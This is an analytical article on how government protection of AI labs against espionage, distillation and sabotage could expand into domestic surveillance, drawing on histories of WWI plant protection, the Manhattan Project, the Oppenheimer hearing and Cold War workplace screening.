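# Government protection of AI labs and the risk of domestic surveillance

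## What is being protected and how protection can become surveillance

Government protection of AI labs is the help that public agencies give companies developing the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to defend against spies, thieves and saboteurs. An agency might warn a lab about a hacking group, check the backgrounds of its engineers, set security standards for its buildings or investigate a theft. This help has grown in the United States since 2024. Governments have previously guarded war factories, the atomic bomb project and power grids, and some officials who set out to protect a technology ended up keeping files on people who posed no danger to it. The worry is that protecting AI labs could expand domestic intelligence, meaning government collection of information about people inside the country to anticipate threats rather than prosecute a known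 crime. It could also give officials power over the companies they protect.

Surveillance becomes overreach when it exceeds its legal authority, targets lawful speech or association, or serves a purpose unrelated to the threat that justified it. Being intrusive does not by itself make it wrong. A bag search at the door of a server hall, for example, is intrusive but probably fine. Keeping a security file on a technician's union meetings is overreach even if nobody broke a rule in compiling it, because it targets lawful association.

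### What an AI lab holds

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without having paid for the research, data and computing behind it. A thief could also take a lab's training methods, the techniques and know-how that make the next model better or cheaper. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with chips, data and engineers, who can then apply it to many models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

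Data centers, the buildings full of chips where models train and run, also need protection. An attacker may want to steal from one or stop it working, and cutting off its power or cooling water would be enough to shut it down.

These assets need different kinds of protection. A lab can keep its weights on a few servers and lock those down. Its methods are spread across code, slides, chat messages and people's memories. Some are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call, so protecting methods means keeping track of people.

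### Who might attack

State hackers are the most capable adversaries. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on data center defense, describes Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. American officials concluded that China had kept access to US communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. Data centers depend on several of those networks.

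An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access steals or leaks information or commits sabotage. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about human sources, including both planted agents and researchers who say too much at a conference. Covering both makes sense for security, since the secret gets out either way, but it also gives the people running an insider-threat program a reason to look at every employee.

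In a distillation attack, the attacker queries a model on a large scale, against its owner's terms, and trains a rival model on the answers, all without breaking into the owner's systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single query of this kind can look harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across many accounts: the same narrow requests, shared payment methods, and synchronized timing.

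Physical attacks range from vandalism to war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project also reports homemade explosives at American sites.

Because of these dangers, even some critics of government secrecy now think the state should do much more. The political scientist Arnold (2025) has written for years about the harms of excessive secrecy, but *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* calls for federal vetting and clearances for people who work on the riskiest models, and for rules that treat those models as state secrets. Arnold argues that a company cannot hold off a determined foreign intelligence service alone, and that arresting a spy after the theft comes too late.

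### Four routes from protection to overreach

Suppose an AI lab trains its models at a data center on the edge of a small town. Guarding the data center could lead to overreach in at least four ways, even if nobody involved wants to build a surveillance state.

Guarding an AI lab's site can turn into watching its workers. In the RAND framework, which has five cumulative security levels, the demands on staff rise steeply with the strength of the attacker. The lowest level, which defends against amateurs, adds almost no measures aimed at employees.

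| Level and attacker | What it adds for staff |
|---|---|
| 2: opportunistic professional hackers | Security training, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3: crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behavior on company systems |
| 4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Insider-risk surveillance, reporting of relationships, travel and social media rules, review of publications |
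| 5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require and do not urge labs to adopt the highest ones. Their specialists disagreed about whether the benefits justify the harm to productivity and company culture. The participants' listed expertise includes security engineering, hardware and human intelligence, but not employment law or privacy. Watching people more closely is only part of the defense. Some of the framework's measures also reduce what any one employee can steal, for instance by splitting the secrets into separately encrypted compartments.

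At the imagined data center, a technician reports a new relationship with a foreign student, as required. The security office checks the technician's social media for signs of recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, finds posts about forming a union, and adds them to the technician's file. The office had a plausible reason to open the file, but the union has nothing to do with espionage.

Efforts to stop attacks can turn into surveillance of critics. Suppose someone firebombs a data center's backup generators and the police have no suspect. An analyst collects the names of residents who spoke against the site's water use at a county meeting and sends the list to other agencies, though none of those residents has threatened anyone. Part of the difficulty is that attackers are rare. If 10,000 people publicly oppose data centers and one is planning an attack, a screening method that always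 catches the attacker and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest will still flag about 100 innocent people. Loose language makes this worse. The American Security Project attributes the homemade explosives to "protesters and anti-AI groups," a description that also fits many people who have only protested peacefully.

Data collected for defense can later be used for other purposes. Suppose cameras at a lab's gate record license plates to catch anyone scouting the site for an attack, and the lab shares the records with the local police. A year later, the police search the records for witnesses to a burglary, and then to find out who drove to a rally across the road. The usual remedy is minimization, which means rules that limit how agencies keep, share and use information about people who are not the target.

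The defense against distillation raises the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic traced one campaign to specific researchers through metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, and it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and "relevant authorities." Rival labs also exchange such information through an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In the cases Anthropic describes, this threat-intelligence sharing had a definite target. But one reseller of access had mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so a search for the attackers could also take in those customers' records. Anthropic also tightened identity checks for educational accounts and security researchers, because attackers had abused those programs.

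Finally, government help can become bargaining power, because a company that needs an agency's help has something to lose by annoying it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at the top two levels might be impossible without government assistance, and Arnold presents federal security spending as a "strategic co-investment" that would strengthen the labs financially. Suppose forty engineers at the data center hold government clearances, and an official who handles the renewals mentions that the agency would also like to see certain customers' conversations with the model. The official makes no threat, but the managers can work out what would happen to the site if the clearances lapsed. No surveillance has taken place yet, but the company is now less likely to refuse it.

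### What the Constitution limits

The Bill of Rights restrains the government, so a private lab that reads its employees' work email is not violating the Constitution, though other laws may apply. This changes if the lab searches on the government's behalf, and close cooperation on security can make it hard to tell whether a search was the lab's own or the government's.

The First Amendment protects speech, the press, peaceful assembly and, as courts read it, association. Officials may not punish someone for campaigning against a data center or for arguing that AI development should stop. The amendment gives people less protection against being watched. An officer who takes notes at a public meeting doesn't punish anyone, but some residents may skip the next meeting as a result.

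The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In a criminal investigation, officers generally need a warrant to search, though emergencies are an exception. To issue a warrant, a judge must find probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe what officers may search and take.

Intelligence agencies follow looser rules than police when they collect foreign intelligence, which is information about what other governments and their agents are doing. For example, Section 702, a US law, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Police work usually starts from a crime and, if it succeeds, can end in a courtroom where the defense may challenge the evidence. Foreign intelligence work usually ends in a secret report, and the people in it may never find out.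 AI lab security involves both kinds of work, because an engineer suspected of passing weights to a foreign service is both a criminal suspect and an intelligence target.

The Supreme Court ruled on domestic security surveillance in 1972, in a case lawyers call *Keith* after the trial judge. The government had used a wiretap without a warrant in a case about the bombing of a Central Intelligence Agency office in Michigan, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *United States v. United States District Court*. The Court held that a neutral magistrate, not the executive branch alone, had to approve such surveillance. The official summary, which vLex carries as *United States v. Plamondon*, weighs the government's duty to protect domestic security against the danger surveillance poses to privacy and free expression. The justices left open what the Constitution requires for surveillance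 of foreign powers and their agents. An official who suspects foreign money behind a local protest therefore has a reason to call the matter foreign.

Information that a company holds about its customers has had weaker legal protection than papers kept in a desk. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to a business takes the risk that the business will pass it to the government. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialed telephone numbers in 1979. It has since narrowed the doctrine for phone location data, most recently in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In that case, police looking for a bank robber had obtained a warrant requiring Google to disclose which phones were near the bank. The Court held that this was a search even though it covered only about two hours and the data was stored on Google's servers. The majority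 compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own. The dissenters answered that the customer had chosen to turn the tracking on.

The reach of the *Chatrie* ruling is unsettled. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally. But the lawyer Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A conversation with a chatbot resembles both a private document and a search query, so one can argue for or against protecting it. *Chatrie* also concerned data that police had demanded, and the Court did not decide what happens when a company volunteers information, as companies do in much threat-intelligence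 sharing.

It matters whether a company is willing to refuse government requests for data. In *Chatrie*, according to Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, the police first sought further data and account details for all 19 phones in the area, and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. They settled on nine phones, three of which led to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

### How to judge a past case

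How relevant any earlier episode is to AI labs depends on whether the threat was real, whether the task of protection caused the surveillance to widen or was merely an excuse for widening it, what the surveillance caught and missed, and what ended it.

The hardest question is whether the need for protection caused the surveillance. It probably did if investigators concentrated on people who could reach the secret or the machinery. If they pursued the same kinds of people in places with nothing to guard, protecting the factory or laboratory was more likely a pretext. Timing also helps, because a threat can't explain a file opened before it arose.

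The results of surveillance are hard to count because agencies may keep successes secret and nobody knows how many spies were deterred. Still, an agency that watched thousands of people and missed the spy inside the building has a weak case that it needed all those files. A court, a legislature, a newspaper or a company may stop a surveillance practice, or the practice may become impossible. In July 2025, a year before the *Chatrie* ruling, Google moved its location records onto users' phones and said it could no longer answer geofence warrants for them.

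Officials' motives for surveillance can be hard to separate. The United States guarded its most sensitive technology most closely during wars and the Cold War, when officials also feared foreigners, labor radicals and communists for other reasons. A munitions worker might have attracted attention because of the job, the worker's politics or both, and the same officials often handled both concerns. Where records survive, comparing that worker with someone of similar politics in an ordinary job can help separate the motives.

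## War factories and the atomic bomb project, 1917–1945

The United States had good reason to guard its factories when it entered the First World War in April 1917. Foreign agents had been operating inside the country largely with impunity for three years, according to Fox's *Bureaucratic Wrangling over Counterintelligence*. The Army could do little about them because its intelligence staff was two officers and two clerks. In May, Secretary of War Newton Baker let an officer named Ralph Van Deman set up a new intelligence bureau. In July, Van Deman started a Plant Protection Section, which placed undercover operatives in defense plants.

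By August, Van Deman's agents were so busy investigating and arresting civilians outside the plants that the Attorney General complained, and Baker ordered them to report enemy agents to the Justice Department instead. This account comes from *The Middle Years (1914-1939)*, a history by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in the 1970s. Baker's order limited arrests more than surveillance. Van Deman went on recruiting railway agents, private detectives from mining companies, informants in the labor movement and volunteers eager to report on their neighbors. Some of their information may have been reliable, but most of it was gossip. In 1918 Baker intervened again, and Van Deman left for overseas duty. Military intelligence then became more careful about arresting civilians but continued to watch them.

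Much of that surveillance concerned labor. The Army had informants at all the major munitions plants who tracked their co-workers' politics and paid particular attention to the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a radical union, according to a University of Washington history of the IWW. In a July 1918 letter published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, the head of naval intelligence in Boston described a similar plan to place men in local plants and hear at once of "enemy activities, threatened labor difficulties, and kindred matters."

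Putting enemy agents and labor disputes on the same list makes some sense if the goal is to keep production going, since a strike can stop a shell factory just as a bomb can. But it also puts workers who want better pay under the same surveillance as saboteurs, and it gives nobody a reason to stop watching them when the war ends. On December 11, 1918, a month after the armistice, an agent reported the hiring of William H. Morris to gather information on the IWW, socialist propaganda and Bolshevik movements. The document, Butterfield's *Report to Agent David S. Groh Concerning the Employment of an Agent* (1918), comes from a Plant Protection Section file on "Bolshevik Agitation."

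By then, protecting war production was a poor explanation for new surveillance. *A Paranoid State* (Strauss, 2012) relates the Army's wartime investigations to the anxieties of the middle and upper classes, which seems a better explanation for a file like this one. But the factories had given the Army a reason to build the network.

Van Deman himself also kept up the habit after the war. When he retired in 1929, the Army gave him two civilian employees and working materials, and he built a huge private collection of files on left-wing activists, from liberals to communists. An Army headquarters kept most of these files until 1968. Three governors of California used the rest to check the backgrounds of people they were considering for state jobs.

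### Stone's limits and how they lapsed

The Bureau of Investigation, the forerunner of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), had also made socialists and the IWW chief targets during the war. According to 1914-1918-online, its agents could avoid the work of gathering evidence by harassing suspects or letting them know they were being watched. After the war, the Bureau ran a division devoted to radicals and helped organize the Palmer Raids, a series of mass arrests of left-wing immigrants. *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a briefing for Congress by the civil liberties group Defending Rights & Dissent, attributes the Bureau's eventual reform to criticism that it spied on political speech and the revelation that its agents had spied on members of Congress who were pursuing a corruption scandal.

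In May 1924, Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone limited the Bureau to investigating violations of law. Agents were to investigate people's conduct, not their opinions, and to work under the direction of the Attorney General or an assistant attorney general. The rule was clear, but it was only one official's instruction, and Congress never wrote it into law.

The rule lapsed without a public decision to abandon it. According to the FBI's own history, President Franklin Roosevelt authorized, through the Secretary of State, investigations of fascist and communist groups in 1936 and strengthened the authorization with a directive in 1939. The Church Committee wrote that the White House had sent the FBI back into collecting intelligence about "ideas and associations." In 1938, FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover told the president that an existing appropriations law was "sufficiently broad" to cover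 an expansion. *FBI Intelligence Authority And Subversion*, an account of how the Bureau acquired these powers, finds no evidence that either Congress, which passed the provision in 1916, or Stone in 1924 meant it to authorize permanent domestic intelligence.

The danger was real. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union were all running intelligence operations against the United States, and the Church Committee accepted that the country needed a way to find and disrupt them. The committee had more trouble understanding why Roosevelt and Congress saw domestic groups as such a threat.

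Officials argued that they needed to learn about sabotage in defense plants before it happened. Their investigations often had only a remote connection to any actual crime, according to a history published by the National Counterintelligence Center, a former government office. In 1940 and 1941 the FBI and a special Justice Department unit used political affiliations and group membership to compile a list of people who might be arrested if war came. One was Ralph Bunche, a political scientist who later won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Bureau marked him for detention in 1941, according to an archival description in SNAC's *United States. Federal Bureau of Investigation*. Bunche had helped found the National Negro Congress, a civil rights group that the FBI considered a communist front.

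### The plant informants

The FBI had meanwhile taken over the protection of defense industries, after discussions with the Army and Navy in October 1938. Two years later it began the Plant Informant Program. The Army and Navy supplied lists of plants, and each FBI field office had to find confidential sources inside the listed plants in its area. By September 1942 the Bureau had 23,746 sources in 3,879 plants, or about six per plant, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

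That number probably overstates how much spying took place. The FBI later defined a confidential source as someone, such as a banker or a landlord, who passed on information they came across in their ordinary work. By the 1970s, agents usually did not pay these people or tell them they had been designated as sources. Some of the plant sources may have been just personnel managers whom an agent could telephone. The sources were generally meant to help investigate suspected espionage, a narrower task than the Army gave its informants in 1918. The committee's short account of the program does not mention any spy or saboteur whom the sources exposed.

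The FBI had other ways to gather information about workers and their communities. It collected the fingerprints of war-production workers, as Air & Space's *How World War II Helped Forge the Modern FBI* describes. It also recruited members of the American Legion, a veterans' organization, as unpaid sources. The Legion had wanted its local posts to investigate subversion themselves, but the Attorney General refused, then approved the FBI's plan to use members as sources.

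The FBI's *Quarterly Summary of National Defense Investigations* (1940), written two months after the plant program began, suggests how broadly the Bureau understood its task. It starts with the Communist Party and organizations that the FBI believed the party had created or infiltrated, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the American Newspaper Guild and the Transport Workers Union. The chapter on espionage starts on page 65 and the one on plant surveys on page 258, though page order is a poor measure of effort. Communists did hold influential positions in some of these groups, but the need to guard factories cannot explain why the summary included the Newspaper Guild, which did not make munitions.

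The plant surveys were a more modest kind of protection. An FBI surveyor would visit a factory, look for weaknesses in its security and recommend changes. According to SNAC's description, the Navy and Army took over most of this work in 1941 and early 1942. In 1945 the FBI began returning to plants to check whether they had followed its advice. The informant program lasted longer, until March 1969, though the FBI cut it back sharply after the war.

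### Security inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a better test of whether heavy security works, because its secret was worth stealing and the Army could do almost anything to protect it. General Leslie Groves ran the project, and John Lansdale, a lawyer serving in the Army, oversaw its security. Lansdale's responsibilities included 400,000 background investigations, according to *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016). The project's counterintelligence detachment grew to 309 officers and enlisted agents, with a headquarters in Tennessee and 11 branch offices.

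Clearance was less strict than those numbers make it seem. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes a routine check for everyone and a more thorough one when the first raised doubts or left gaps, as it often did for scientists who had recently come from Europe. But trained people were scarce and Groves wanted the bomb quickly, so officials weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute, and sometimes hired people whom a security officer alone would have rejected.

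Groves relied more on compartmentalization, which allowed workers only the classified information their jobs required. Plant blueprints were distributed in pieces so that no one could work out the whole design. Factories split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one plant in Tennessee, officials gave the staff a plausible but false explanation of what the plant was making. When the laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos needed to work together, Groves and their directors wrote an agreement listing which subjects people could discuss and who could discuss them.

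Participants disagreed about how much compartmentalization slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, because scientists in different compartments never put two halves of an idea together. Groves believed that compartments made people more efficient by keeping them at their own jobs. Neither man was a neutral judge, and the case of Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, is harder to dismiss. He left Los Alamos after a month, partly because the secrecy made the work feel impossible.

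Compartmentalization also applied to Congress. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so officials briefed a few leaders of each chamber, who kept the project secret from nearly all other members. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel, who had heard rumors of waste, demanded to inspect a site before approving more money. Officials persuaded him not to object on the House floor and promised a visit. Five members toured the Tennessee site that May, two months before the first bomb test. Until then, the secrecy meant to protect the bomb from enemies had also prevented most of Congress from asking how the Army was spending the money or treating its workers.

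The bomb project's security staff read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that might reveal the project. In June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium. The Army began regularly censoring mail at Los Alamos late that year. Agents also set up listening posts and carried concealed recording devices.

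Finally, some agents worked undercover. One worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, and another did so well as a bellhop that the hotel promoted him to bell captain, as Aftergood recounts in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). Others took jobs in the project's own laboratories and offices. Several leading scientists had bodyguards from the counterintelligence detachment.

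The Army's official history of the Manhattan Project records more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion, more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) gives the same totals but calls the espionage cases confirmed, while the official history calls them suspected.

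Investigators never definitely traced any sabotage of the atomic bomb project to enemy agents. When huge magnets failed at one plant, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt left by the manufacturer. At another plant, someone drove nails through the covering of electric cables, and the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. The enemy did interrupt production once, on March 10, 1945, when a Japanese balloon that had drifted across the Pacific hit a power line connected to the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, and briefly shut down its reactors. The plant's automatic safety devices worked, and no informant could have helped. The guards may still have deterred some attackers.

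### Oppenheimer and the Berkeley scientists

The project's investigators had more success against Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California. In February 1943 the FBI and Army counterintelligence learned that information from the laboratory was reaching Soviet officials. A Communist Party leader had advised a party member who worked there to stay and learn about the secret research. That employee and others were passing information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. After agents identified the suspects, the laboratory fired them, and the Army drafted those it could into posts where it could watch them.

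The search also led to J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Groves had just chosen to direct Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had given money to communist-supported causes and had friends and relatives who were or had been communists, but he had never joined the party. Some of the Berkeley suspects seemed to be his associates. In June, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash concluded that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party." Pash suggested assigning him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves read the report, visited Los Alamos and in July ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project."

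That August, Oppenheimer told Pash that someone at the University of California was acting as a go-between for the Soviets, but refused to name him. When Groves eventually ordered him to answer, Oppenheimer named Haakon Chevalier, a professor of Romance languages and a close friend. The university soon dismissed Chevalier, though according to the National Counterintelligence Center's history, he probably never passed on any secrets. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, partly because of his past associations and his handling of the Chevalier affair.

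At Berkeley, watching the left could serve a real security purpose. According to Oppenheimer, an official of a scientists' and engineers' union had recruited Chevalier, and the union was trying to organize the laboratory at the time. An investigator looking at that official had a specific allegation of espionage to check, but it would not have justified opening files on everyone who wanted to join the union.

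### The spies the project missed

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come to Los Alamos with a British team, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, each gave the Soviet Union a large part of what he knew about the bomb. Yet in 1944, Aftergood reports, the official history still expressed confidence that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. The project's agents learned of the spying at Los Alamos only in the late summer of 1945, after the war. British authorities arrested Fuchs in 1950. Hall admitted to spying only after the US government released decoded Soviet cables in 1995 that identified him.

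Investigators at Berkeley had been pursuing Soviet agents since early 1943, which is hard to reconcile with the "huge blind spot" about the Soviet Union, then an American ally, that The New York Times blames. The investigators knew that the Soviets were seeking the bomb, but not whom they had recruited at Los Alamos.

The case of the chemist Clarence Hiskey is less famous than those of Fuchs and Hall but shows more of what went wrong. Hiskey had come to the FBI's attention as a communist in 1941, and former professors described him to Army investigators as "an out-and-out Red." He still got a job on the project in New York and later moved to its Chicago laboratory. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) recounts that Hiskey was working for Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer living in the United States illegally. In 1944 the Army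 received a tip that Hiskey was a communist, began following him and saw him meet Adams. It then called him up for military service and sent him to a base near the Arctic Circle. By that summer, Adams had sent Moscow thousands of pages on the bomb, though some may have come from sources other than Hiskey.

Nobody went to prison for it. Agents had found notes about the project in Adams's hotel room, but prosecutors could not use them because the agents had broken in without a warrant. The Army also opposed a wartime prosecution because a trial would have revealed the bomb's existence. Adams evaded FBI surveillance in January 1946 and reached the Soviet Union. A lawful search might have saved the case, but asking for a warrant in 1944 would have meant telling a judge something about the secret project.

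It is hard to conclude from this record that the project needed more surveillance. It had already investigated hundreds of thousands of people and read the mail at Los Alamos. The Army had enough warning about Hiskey but hired him anyway. Officials had already decided to overlook his file, so more reports about his politics would probably not have changed their decision.

Politics was a clue in the cases at Berkeley and Chicago, but a very weak one by itself. The FBI estimated in 1940 that the Communist Party had about 74,560 members. Klehr and Haynes name six people inside the project who passed secrets to the Soviets, including Fuchs, Hall and Hiskey. Even if all six had belonged to the party, along with another sixty spies whom nobody ever caught, fewer than one member in a thousand would have been an atomic spy. Investigators did much better when they looked for people who had both access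 to the secret and contact with Soviet intelligence. The FBI would have learned more by following Adams than by attending another party meeting, and decoded Soviet messages eventually exposed Hall.

Removing a suspect's access worked well. Firing the Berkeley employees cut off their supply of secrets, and sending Hiskey to the Arctic made him much less useful to Adams. Agents could act quickly because they did not need courtroom proof to move someone away from the bomb, but people could therefore lose their jobs on weak evidence. Martin Kamen, a chemist, lost his job at the Radiation Laboratory over contacts with Soviet officials, though Klehr and Haynes find no evidence that he took large amounts of information.

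Fuchs is the hardest case for this approach because he needed the secrets to do his job and could carry them out in his head, much as an AI researcher can carry a training method out of a lab. Compartmentalization could limit what else he learned, but it could not stop him from giving away the part he was working on. It also restricted the free exchange that Szilard and Condon thought the work required.

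## Clearances, defense workplaces and the Church Committee, 1946–1978

In August 1946 Congress transferred control of the atomic bomb from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but kept the background checks. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, no contractor could give anyone access to "restricted data" until the FBI had investigated the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had decided that access would not endanger the country. Restricted data meant information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power, unless the AEC decided it was safe to publish. Veterans of the Manhattan Project could keep their access while the FBI investigated them.

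In his hurry, General Groves had sometimes hired people for the Manhattan Project before their background checks were finished. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required a file on everyone with access to restricted data and specified that investigators look into each person's associations. An agent who asked neighbors about a machinist's political friends was doing what Congress had ordered. The vetting also no longer depended on a war, so the end of a war would not prompt anyone to ask whether the country still needed it.

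The FBI soon had more of these cases than it wanted. In 1947 it agreed to investigate whole companies and all their top officers whenever the AEC asked, according to the National Archives' *Classification 116*, a guide to the resulting files. It also agreed to investigate the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. This was reasonable because the staff would see secrets too, but it meant that the FBI kept files on some of the people who supervised the program. By 1951 the "enormous volume" of cases had led the Bureau to lobby for a change in the law. The next year Congress moved most of the contractor investigations to the Civil Service Commission, the government's personnel agency. The FBI kept the most sensitive jobs, and under *Public Law 165* (1953) the Commission had to send it any case that raised doubts about a person's loyalty. The test of character, associations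 and loyalty is still in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer had received his wartime clearance over the objections of Army investigators. The AEC reviewed his file in 1947 and cleared him again. He then became one of the government's most influential scientific advisers. In 1949 he argued against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which made him enemies. One of them, Lewis Strauss, became chairman of the AEC in 1953. That November William Borden, a former director of the congressional committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended his clearance in December.

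A three-member board led by Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, heard the case in April and May 1954. The members spent a week reading the FBI's file before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and could not see much of it. The AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, had both a clearance and the file, which included a transcript of Oppenheimer's 1943 conversation with Boris Pash about a go-between for the Soviets. Oppenheimer hadn't known that Pash was recording him. When Robb asked about the conversation, he got Oppenheimer to contradict the transcript and to admit that he had told Pash a "cock-and-bull story." Meanwhile, the FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and sending Strauss reports that covered Oppenheimer's discussions with his lawyers.

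The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC agreed by four to one on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Its majority based the decision on his associations and defects in his character, not on his advice about the hydrogen bomb.

The file showed that Oppenheimer had lied to a security officer about an attempt at espionage, and officials could reasonably consider that when deciding whether to trust him with secrets. But Groves had known most of the story in 1943, and the AEC had known it in 1947. The main change by 1954 was Oppenheimer's position in a fight over weapons policy. The Army had recorded him to find a Soviet agent, and eleven years later the recording helped his opponents remove him as an adviser. No rule had limited how long the government could keep the recording or what officials could use it for.

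In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's work, vacated the decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. She did so because the commission had broken its own rules, and she did not decide whether he should have had a clearance.

### Three challenges to workplace security

In 1950, during the Korean War, Congress authorized the president to protect ships and harbors from sabotage, and President Truman had the Coast Guard decide who could work on American merchant ships. The Coast Guard checked more than 800,000 seamen and dockworkers against government files and refused papers to several thousand, fewer than one in a hundred.

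A seaman who failed the screening received a form letter that gave only the general basis for the decision. He could appeal to a board with one member each from the Coast Guard, management and labor, but the board could only make a recommendation. He had to prove that he was safe to employ without knowing what anyone had said about him. The board often knew little more than he did. The chairman in San Francisco testified that he had no idea who the informants were or whether their stories were firsthand or fourth-hand.

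Lawrence Parker, who suspected he had lost his work for supporting a left-wing union, sued with several other seamen. The trial judge ordered the Coast Guard to give them more detail about the charges but let it withhold anything that might identify an informer. In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one that this was still unfair. Judge Walter Pope gave the example of a seaman accused of insulting the flag in a private conversation. The Coast Guard would have to withhold the charge, because he would remember whom he had been talking to. But if he were told the charge, he might be able to show that the informer was a bitter rival for a union job.

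The court barred the Coast Guard from enforcing its regulations against the seamen. It accepted that the government could screen people who worked on ships, and it left open whether a fairer program could still limit the questioning of informers. Pope also worried that the practice would spread to other workers. Train crews, track inspectors and the people who packed munitions had as many chances to commit sabotage as a ship's cook, so an argument for secret accusations against seamen would apply to them too.

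The ruling produced a rare test of how much evidence a secret screening program had. By June 1958 the Coast Guard had given papers to more than 300 people whom it had earlier refused. It then looked for cases in which it could revoke the papers after a fair hearing. The National Security Council's *Briefing Note for the February 26 NSC Meeting* (1959) reports that the Coast Guard had succeeded in two cases and had judged the evidence or witnesses insufficient for the moment in 99. The program had excluded people for years but could rarely show outsiders why. This doesn't prove that the other people were harmless, because some informants would not come forward, potential witnesses were at sea, and the Coast Guard lacked money for witness fees.

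Officials still trusted their files. At the meeting, Alan Belmont of the FBI reported that 357 people had recovered their papers. He described them as very dangerous and said they included saboteurs whom the Bureau would want to pick up in a war. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 397th NSC Meeting* (1959) mentions no sabotage by any of them since they had gone back to work. Gordon Gray, now the national security adviser, presented the problem to President Eisenhower, who complained that the country should not be "so confoundedly limited by its Constitution" in keeping such people out.

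Eisenhower asked why nobody had appealed *Parker* to the Supreme Court. Attorney General William Rogers answered that it was a poor test case. Rogers had explained in a letter the day before that seamen worked for neither the government nor its contractors, so it would be better to defend the use of secret informants in a more critical program. He was waiting for another case, which concerned a defense engineer.

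William Greene joined the Engineering and Research Corporation in 1937 as a junior engineer and draftsman and rose to general manager. He was credited with a flight simulator and a rocket launcher that the Navy used. The military had cleared him three times, but in 1951 a security board decided to revoke his access because he had associated with communists and visited Soviet officials between 1943 and 1947. Greene replied that the suspected communists were friends of his former wife, whose politics he didn't share, and that he had gone to the Soviet embassy to sell the company's products. Company executives confirmed the sales trips. An appeal board restored his access to secret work in January 1952.

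Fifteen months later the Secretary of the Navy overruled that board without a hearing. The company had to let Greene go. He had been earning $18,000 a year, and the best job he could find was with an architectural firm at $4,400.

Greene eventually got a second hearing, but at both hearings he was unable to question the people who had informed on him. Board members asked his witnesses whether his old house was dirty and whether his former wife slept on a board "to keep the common touch." One charge was that he had attended a 1947 dinner given by an alleged communist front, which several Supreme Court justices had also attended.

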